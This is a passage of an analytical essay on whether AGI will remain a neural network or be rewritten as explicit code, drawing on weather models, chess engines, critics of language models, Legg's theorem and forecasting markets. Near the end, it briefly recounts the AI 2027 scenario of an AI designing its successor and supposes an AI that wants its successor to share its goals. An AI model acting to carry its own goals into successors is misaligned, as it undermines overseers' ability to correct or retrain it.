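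This is simulation overhead, in the same sense as for the brain. The physical model calculates what each small parcel of air does, while the network predicts their combined behavior directly. It can do this because Lam and colleagues trained it on 39 years of past weather, in which similar patterns developed in similar ways.

Relying on past examples is also a weakness of learned weather models. In 2025, Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues found that ECMWF's physical model was still better than GraphCast and other learned models at forecasting record-breaking heat, cold and wind. The physical model's equations still hold in unprecedented conditions, for which a network has no training examples. The learned models also still depend on physical models. Their training data came from a physical model that had filled in the gaps between past observations, and GraphCast and AIFS both start each forecast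 from an estimate of the current weather produced with one.

### Which tasks favour which form

Knowing the exact rules doesn't guarantee that a program will beat a network, because even short rules can take too many steps to produce an answer. This is true of both weather and chess. The rules of chess fit on a page, and a short program could in principle find the true value of any position by playing out every possible continuation, but in practice it would never finish.

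| Task | Exact rules? | Steps to apply them | Cheaper form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding on a 113-hour clock | Yes | 3 | Program, by a factor of about 420,000 |
| Checking that a chess move is legal | Yes | Few | Program |
| Finding the value of a chess position | Yes | Too many for any computer | Network, by about 2.5 against handwritten estimates |
| Forecasting ten days of weather | Nearly | Over a trillion | Network, by about 1,000 |
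| Recognising a dog in a photograph | None known | – | Network |

When the rules take too long to apply, a network can learn from examples of their results to estimate them quickly. Stockfish's first networks learned from positions the engine had scored by searching several moves ahead, and GraphCast learned from the output of a physical model. This only works if an estimate is good enough. A chess engine can tolerate a slightly wrong score, because its search compares many of them, but one wrong bit in a bank balance or a password check makes the whole answer wrong.

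Tasks that need a lot of stored knowledge also favour networks. Sorting tweets by emotion, like recognising a face, depends on many weak clues, which a program would have to store too. This helps explain why the tweet circuit lost so much accuracy, because its short rules had room for only some of the clues. It is also why logic gate networks need 48,000 gates to recognise digits, but even with 61 million gates are still much less accurate than ordinary networks on photographs.

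As with the restaurant bill, the system that needs the least computation is often a mixture of ordinary code and a network. Stockfish generates moves and searches with ordinary code, and uses a network only to evaluate positions, because nobody has written rules that do it as well. Its programmers got their factor of 1,100 by optimising the network for a CPU, with whole numbers, few active inputs and no repeated work. Fewer of these optimisations work for a large language model, because the inputs to each layer are mostly nonzero and a new token changes nearly all of them.

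## Will AGI keep the neural network form?

The chess engine Stockfish is part neural network and part ordinary code, so there is no simple answer to whether it is a neural network. AGI may turn out the same way, with a network at its core that passes more and more of the work to code.

"Replacing neural networks" can also mean different amounts of change. A developer could swap the transformer for another kind of network, as hybrid models partly do. A more radical design could avoid matrix multiplication but still learn by gradient descent, as logic gate networks do. Only a system with no learned weights at its core would abandon the neural form completely. Whether AGI keeps that form may also differ between the first AGI, which people will probably build mostly from existing methods, and later systems designed by AI.

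### What the critics would change

Most of the best-known critics of language models want to keep neural networks. Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta for over a decade, thinks language models can't reach human-level intelligence because they predict words instead of modelling the world. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he proposed a system that predicts an abstract summary of what will happen next and uses that prediction to plan. He designed every part so that gradient descent can train it.

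Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, objects that language models imitate text and stop learning once their training ends. He wants AI to learn continually from the results of its own actions. In 2024 Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues showed that networks trained in the ordinary way on a long series of tasks gradually lose their ability to learn. Their solution was to keep resetting a few of the least useful units, and the result is still a neural network.

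The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus proposes combining networks with explicit rules, variables and stores of knowledge. François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles for testing AI, thinks general intelligence means putting together a new program for each new problem. In 2025 he co-founded Ndea, a company that uses networks to guide the search for such programs.

Sublime makes the broadest criticism, arguing that deep networks themselves are a poor basis for AGI. He cites AlphaStar, a DeepMind system from 2019 that beat professional players at the video game StarCraft II. At first it could play only one of the game's three races, and it couldn't adapt to unfamiliar maps, as even weak human players can. He also cites AlphaGo Zero, which played 196 million games of Go against itself. At two hours per game, a person would need about 44,750 years to play that many.

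| Critic | Main change | What trained networks would still do |
|---|---|---|
| Sutton | Continual learning from experience | Almost everything |
| LeCun | Predicting abstract states, and planning with them | Almost everything |
| Marcus | Adding explicit rules and knowledge | Part of the work |
| Chollet | Searching for a new program for each problem | Guide the search |
| Sublime | Not relying on current deep networks as the basis | Narrower tasks |

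AlphaStar and AlphaGo Zero each learned a single game, but language models have since learned many tasks without being trained on each one individually. Their need for large amounts of data is still a serious weakness, but a neural network that learned from much less data would solve that problem as well as an explicit program would.

### Turning a finished mind into code

Moravec, who estimated the brain's computing power from the retina, also imagined that a very powerful compiler might remove the need to understand the brain. It would convert a neuron-by-neuron simulation into efficient code that gives the same outputs but looks more like a traditional AI program. He accepted that such a compiler would need superhuman mental powers, though perhaps only narrow ones.

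Some people who write about AI safety expect an AGI to study its own weights, work out which algorithms they contain, and rewrite them as ordinary software. Their favourite example is the network that adds on a 113-hour clock, which does 420,000 times as many operations as the three-line program. A designer can go straight to the finished method, whereas gradient descent can only reach methods that it can approach through small improvements, and the network then has to carry them out with large matrices. Evolution is limited in a similar way. It never produced a jet engine, because half a jet engine doesn't help an animal fly.

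The main disagreement is about how much of a mind's work resembles addition. Suppose code could take over a share s of a model's computation at no cost. The total would fall by a factor of

1 ÷ (1 − s)

If code could take over 10% of a network's computation, the whole system would become at most 1.1 times as efficient. Taking over half would make it at most twice as efficient, and a 100-fold gain would require at least 99%. Nobody has measured this share for a large model. Sceptics expect it to be small, because most thinking consists of broad associations between things a mind knows. Even planning, which a programmer can write as a search, works well only if something guesses well which options are worth exploring, as a network does in Stockfish.

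The estimate of s should also exclude work that models already do with tools. A model that writes a program to solve a Sudoku avoids most of the overhead without anyone reading its weights.

A neural network rewritten in another form would still have to store all the knowledge in the original. In controlled experiments, Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li (2024) found that language models can store about two bits of factual knowledge per weight. At that rate, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights could hold about 5.6 trillion bits, or 700 gigabytes.

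But it could change how many of them the computer has to read. A program can answer a question about cooking by looking up a few recipes, without reading the rest of its database. This seems a more promising source of savings than finding hidden formulas, because it doesn't require the knowledge to be simple. Mixtures of experts and the lookup tables in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash already partly do this.

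Moravec's compiler would also have to check that the new version matches the old one. It could never compare them on every prompt, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰ possible prompts of just 100 tokens. It would have to prove that they match or accept some differences. Those differences can be large. The circuit for classifying tweets kept only about a third of the original network's lead over a simple word count.

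A network can also keep learning after developers release it. With a compiled program, a person or another AI would have to edit the code or repeat the conversion whenever the program had something new to learn. This matters much more for a system that has to keep up with the world than for arithmetic, which never changes.

### Yudkowsky and Cannell on undiscovered algorithms

An AI wouldn't have to start from existing weights, because it might discover a completely different algorithm. Yudkowsky is confident that far more efficient algorithms exist. Cannell's *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* quotes him arguing that the brain's software is less than 1% efficient, and that a skilled designer could build general intelligence with fewer operations per second than the brain uses.

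Part of his argument is that a digital computer can use some algorithms that would be hopelessly slow in a brain. Neurons are so slow that the brain can do only about 100 steps in sequence per second, while a processor can do billions. A fast sequential machine can imitate many slow parts by computing each one in turn, but adding more slow parts doesn't speed up a calculation in which each step needs the result of the one before.

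Cannell replies that a chip with 100 billion transistors wastes nearly all of them if it executes one instruction at a time. A B200 performs 7.7 × 10¹⁵ four-bit operations per second, while a single processor core performs about 3 × 10⁹ operations per second if each has to wait for the last. A purely sequential program would need 2.6 million times fewer operations than a network to finish sooner, assuming the network keeps the GPU busy. This comparison is rough because a processor core handles 64 bits at a time, but the required reduction is still large. A program for multiplying two large numbers can achieve it, but it isn't obvious that a program for understanding a conversation could.

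Cannell also thinks that researchers would have seen signs of a vastly better method by now. Evolution arrived at similar neural solutions in several separate lineages, and AI researchers later did too. He compares the search for better methods to video game development, where programmers approach the limits of each new generation of hardware within a few years. He concludes that "giant inscrutable matrices" are probably close to the best possible method.

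The argument from evolution is weak evidence about digital computers, because brains evolved from cells, which can't do a billion exact steps in a row as a computer can. The video game comparison is better, but game programmers know what picture they want on the screen, whereas nobody has a precise description of general intelligence to optimise.

The history of AI partly supports both views. Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to train a language model to a given level had halved about every eight months since 2012, which amounts to a factor of about 180 over five years. Yudkowsky is therefore right that early methods were very inefficient. But researchers made these gains gradually, as Cannell would expect, by improving neural networks and their training. Cannell argues mostly against a sudden gain of several orders of magnitude, and his case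 allows for many more improvements of this kind.

### Programs that come with a proof

Safety is another reason, besides efficiency, to want explicit software. In *Provably safe systems* (2023), the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that powerful AI should run only if there is a mathematical proof that it meets its safety requirements. They proposed training neural networks, then using AI tools to extract what the networks had learned and turn it into code that people could verify. MIPS, which Tegmark helped develop, does this for tiny networks.

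A proof needs an exact statement of the claim. A programmer can precisely define "never transfer money without a valid signature", but nobody can define "never cause harm" that precisely. Rewriting a network as code wouldn't solve this problem.

Where an exact requirement does exist, developers may be able to guarantee that a system meets it without removing the network. The network can produce a proposed action together with a proof that it's allowed, and a small, trusted program can check the proof before the action is taken. Checking a proof is much easier than finding one, so the checker can be simple even if the network is enormous. Tegmark and Omohundro rely on this difference themselves. It's a good reason to put explicit software around a network, but it gives much less support for replacing the network.

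After debating Yudkowsky in 2023, the programmer George Hotz wrote on his blog, geohot, that their main disagreement was whether AIs will look like formal systems or "inscrutable weight matrices". Hotz expects AIs to remain weight matrices forever.

One of their disputes suggests another reason for an AI to become an explicit program. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each does better still by defecting, whatever the other does. Two AIs could avoid mutual defection if each could read the other's code and prove that it would cooperate. Researchers have shown that this works for certain simple formal agents. Hotz doubts that practical AI systems could prove this about each other, and says he would never show his source code to someone he was negotiating with. But a negotiator might show it if refusing meant losing the deal.

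He also argues that programmers rarely use languages designed for proofs because it's harder to find working programs in them. AI systems have since become far better at writing machine-checked proofs, so this obstacle is shrinking, but stating what to prove is just as hard as before.

### What gradient descent gives in return

The strongest reason to expect AGI to remain a neural network is that gradient descent finds solutions that nobody knows how to write. It can do this because each training step calculates how a small change to each weight would affect the error on an example. In a network with 100 billion weights, testing them one at a time would take 100 billion runs. Backpropagation, which works backwards through the layers, gives all the answers with about as much computation as three runs.

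A small change to ordinary code usually breaks it or does nothing, and a failed test rarely shows which line to change, or how. With only 20 possible instructions per line, there are about 10¹³⁰ possible 100-line programs. Gemini 2.5 Flash needed only 89 rounds on average to write its game-playing programs because a language model can avoid most of the bad ones, but the search then depends on a neural network to guide it.

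People have also tried to write general knowledge by hand. Douglas Lenat began the Cyc project in 1984 to give a computer common sense, and over four decades his team entered about 30 million facts and rules, which took around 2,000 person-years. At 100 bits per entry, a rough assumption, that is 3 billion bits. Kimi K3 may hold nearly 1,900 times as many, and writing that much by hand at Cyc's pace would take almost 4 million person-years. An AGI could do without much of what a language model stores, because it is trivia, but even a hundredth would be far too much to write by hand.

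Sutton's 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* draws a general rule from cases like this. He argued that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that improve with more computation have beaten methods that rely on what people know about a problem. Researchers built their own knowledge into programs for chess, Go, speech and vision. This helped at first, but systems with less built-in knowledge and more computation eventually overtook those programs.

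In "The Bitter Lesson", Sutton recommends two methods, learning and search, though the essay is often cited in favour of neural networks. Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, won mainly by searching and used no neural network. If AI systems someday use huge amounts of computation to search for explicit programs, and those programs beat neural networks, the bitter lesson will still hold. The essay is a strong argument against an AGI that people write by hand, but it has little bearing on whether machines could write one as an explicit program.

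### Legg's theorem

In 2006 Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, proved that a powerful predictor can't be simple. The theorem is about programs that read a sequence of zeros and ones and guess each digit before reading it. A program "learns" a sequence if all its guesses are right after some point. The complexity of a sequence or a predictor, written K, is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it.

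For every predictor p there is a sequence that p can never learn, because each digit is the opposite of p's guess:

next digit = 1 − p(digits so far)

Suppose a predictor guesses 0 first and then always repeats the last digit, and each digit of the sequence is the opposite of its guess. It guesses 0, so the first digit is 1. It then guesses 1, so the second is 0. Continuing this way gives 101010…, a very simple pattern that the predictor gets wrong every time. A better predictor could learn that pattern, but it would fail on another sequence.

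To write down the troublesome sequence x, a programmer needs only the predictor and a short instruction to reverse its guesses. If that instruction takes c bits, then K(x) is at most K(p) + c. Now suppose p can learn every sequence with a complexity of up to n bits. It can't learn x, so x must have a complexity above n, and therefore

K(p) > n − c

A program that can learn every sequence of up to a billion bits of complexity must itself be about a billion bits long. Legg also showed that predictors only slightly longer than this exist. But past a certain level of complexity, no fixed system of mathematics can prove that a particular predictor is that powerful.

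Wyeth applies this to AI in *Glass box learners want to be black box*. The code that trains a transformer is fairly short, and the complexity appears in the trained model. Wyeth thinks an elegant algorithm for intelligence probably exists too, but would learn and modify itself until it looked like noise. A comment on the essay illustrates this with the fact that tyres are usually black. An AI whose source code contains this fact must also contain countless others, so the code will be a mess. Otherwise, the AI has to learn such facts, and they will end up in whatever it builds for itself.

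Legg's theorem, however, doesn't favour networks over other software. It sets a minimum length for a predictor, whatever its form, so 700 gigabytes of rules and tables would satisfy it as easily as 700 gigabytes of network weights. It also covers every possible sequence, including ones constructed to defeat the predictor, and the real world isn't constructed that way. Still, it undermines the hope for an AGI that fits on a few pages and that people can read from beginning to end.

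Wyeth also mentions Blum's speedup theorem, which matters for any attempt to measure representation overhead. Certain artificial problems have no fastest program, because for every program another is much faster on almost all inputs. "The best explicit program" may therefore not exist even in theory. Nobody has shown that ordinary tasks behave like this, and in practice the comparison is always with the best known program.

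### The hardware lottery

In 2020 the computer scientist Sara Hooker coined the term "hardware lottery" for cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, rather than because it is better than the alternatives. Neural networks lost this lottery for decades. Researchers had worked out the main training method by the 1980s, but the computers of the time were bad at running it. In Hooker's example, a network learned to recognise cats in 2012 using 16,000 CPU cores, and a year later other researchers did the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs.

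Hardware now favours neural networks. An instruction on an older Arm processor takes 250 picojoules by Dally's figures, while a four-bit operation on a busy B200 takes about 0.13. An explicit program running on such a processor therefore has to use roughly 1,900 times fewer operations than a network to save any energy. A program for addition easily does, but one that needed a hundredth of a network's operations would still use more energy than the network. A newer processor, or a chip designed for explicit programs, could narrow the gap, but chip companies have little reason to build a specialised chip before there are programs that need it.

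Hooker's argument also weakens some of the evidence for neural networks. If they lead partly because Nvidia and Google have spent years making chips for them, their success doesn't show that nothing better exists. That head start also suggests that a replacement would have to be much better, and quickly, to attract the money to catch up. Analog arrays and mortal computers, the alternatives to digital chips, wouldn't help explicit programs either, because they suit neural networks even better than GPUs do.

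### How long a replacement would take

A new method takes time to grow from a small experiment into a frontier model. The transformer took three years to get from its first paper, in 2017, to GPT-3. Researchers proposed a linear version of attention in 2020, and a model with nearly three trillion weights used the design in 2026. Both were changes to neural networks, so they could use existing chips, software and training data. A method without learned weights would probably take longer.

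Legg himself expects AGI sooner than that. In November 2026 he put the chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). By minimal AGI, he means a system that can do the kinds of mental work that people typically can. If it arrives by then, companies have about a year to build it, which is hardly enough to train one new generation of models, so the first AGI would almost certainly have a neural network at its core. This argument is much weaker if AGI is 15 years away. Rapid progress in automated research could weaken it too, because AI might develop a new method much faster than people have so far.

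### What researchers and forecasters expect

AAAI (2025), a leading scientific association for AI, surveyed researchers for a report on the future of the field. About 76% of respondents thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. According to *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*, 67% of the 475 people in the sample worked at universities and 19% at companies.

This result is weaker evidence about neural networks than it seems, since LeCun and Sutton both doubt that scaling will be enough but would still build AGI from networks. A more relevant finding, reported by The Decoder, is that 60% of respondents thought at least half of the methods needed for human-like thinking would have to be symbolic, meaning based on explicit rules and symbols. That would be a big change, though Stockfish might already fit the description, since its search is symbolic. The survey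 is more than a year and a half old, a long time in this field, and people at the companies building the largest models made up only a small part of the sample.

A public bet gives a sharper test of one narrow question, whether transformers will keep their lead. In 2022 Sasha Rush of Cornell Tech bet Jonathan Frankle, then at Harvard, that they would not. Frankle wins if a "Transformer-like model" still has the best results on most language benchmarks on January 1, 2027.

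Rush made the bet after studying S4, a network that carries a compact summary of the text forward instead of comparing every pair of tokens. He told Potts (2022), in *Podcast episode*, that nothing important in the transformer's core structure had changed in its first five years. He still hoped that a small laboratory would invent something radically new, but within months of making the bet he expected to lose it. Companies that train very large models have to plan years ahead, so they avoid risky changes. Rush also described a loop in which chip designers build support for transformers into hardware, which makes transformers harder to replace.

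Forecasters have mostly agreed with him about the result. The forecasting site Metaculus (2024) shows a 98% chance that transformers will still lead, based on forecasts from 19 people. Manifold's play-money market *Is attention all you need?* shows 64%, though the two figures may come from different dates.

With less than a month to go, the main uncertainty is what counts as a transformer. According to a comment on the Manifold market, Rush would accept a mixture of experts if the experts are transformers. Hybrids such as Kimi K3, whose attention layers are mostly linear, are harder to classify, and the leading American companies don't publish their designs.

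Manifold's *Will the first AGI be a transformer model?* avoids this problem by counting linear attention as attention, so Kimi K3 would probably qualify. Traders there put the chance at 44%. The other 56% covers every alternative, including new kinds of neural network, so this isn't a forecast that AGI will be explicit software. Rush's wager has the same limitation, because S4 is also trained by gradient descent. If S4 had won, the architecture would have changed, but it would still have been a neural network.

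AI companies are openly looking for a new architecture. According to Dubach's *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told students he would bet that there is another architecture to find that would improve on transformers as much as transformers improved on LSTMs. Huxiu's *Transformer奠基人Noam Shazeer离开Google加入OpenAI，担任架构研究负责人* (2026) reports that Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's inventors, left Google in June to lead architecture research at OpenAI. The article describes a growing view in the industry that transformers are bad at keeping track of a changing situation, because a long context is more like a pile of old notes than a memory the model can update.

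Smaller companies are trying to fix the same weakness. In *What Comes After Transformers?*, Lorica (2026) interviews Zuzanna Stamirowska, the head of Pathway, which is developing neural networks that learn from experience and reason in latent space, using internal vectors instead of words. Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* compares 102 language models by their attention mechanisms and other design features, and all of them are neural networks too. The industry is investing in a successor to the transformer, but there is little sign of a comparable effort to replace learned weights.

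### Successors designed by AI

An AGI that designed its own successor wouldn't have to follow the habits of human researchers. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, describes how this might happen. An AI called Agent-4 learns to understand its own workings, untangles them, and becomes faster and more rational. It then uses what it learned to design a more powerful system, Agent-5.

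The scenario describes neural circuits with a cleaner design, not a network rewriting itself as a program. Agent-5's new architecture could still use learned weights. The scenario is also fiction, however carefully researched, so it is evidence only of what some forecasters find plausible.

Automated research so far has mostly produced better neural networks. In 2020, Esteban Real and colleagues at Google built AutoML-Zero, which started with empty programs, repeatedly changed them at random, and kept the programs that learned best. It rediscovered small neural networks trained by gradient descent. The researchers had not built in either the networks or the training method, but they had provided vectors and matrices, which made that outcome much more likely.

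In 2025 ASI-Arch, a system built on language models, proposed and tested new architectures on its own. It ran 1,773 experiments and reported 106 successful designs, all forms of linear attention. Because it started from an existing linear-attention model, its results are weak evidence of what an AI would choose with complete freedom.

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in the same year, is better evidence that AI will sometimes use ordinary code instead of a neural network. It uses Gemini models to write programs, tests them and improves the best ones. One of its programs helps assign jobs to machines in Google's data centres, and recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing capacity. Google's engineers chose this program over a neural network because it performed better and was easier to understand, debug and deploy. AlphaEvolve also made neural networks more efficient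 to train, by speeding up a matrix multiplication routine used in training Gemini.

None of these projects proposed a non-neural replacement for a language model. This is weak evidence about later systems, because people chose the goals and starting points, and none of the AIs was an AGI.

A more capable AI would have good reasons to move some of its work into code. If a company spends $10 billion a year on running a model, a program that takes over a tenth of the computation saves nearly $1 billion every year, while the company pays to find it only once. An AI that wanted its successor to share its goals might also prefer parts that it could check line by line. In either case, it could replace one component at a time, starting with the tasks whose rules are short and leaving the rest of the network in place. Present evidence suggests that a large part of intelligence doesn't have short rules,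 which would limit how much of the network it could replace.
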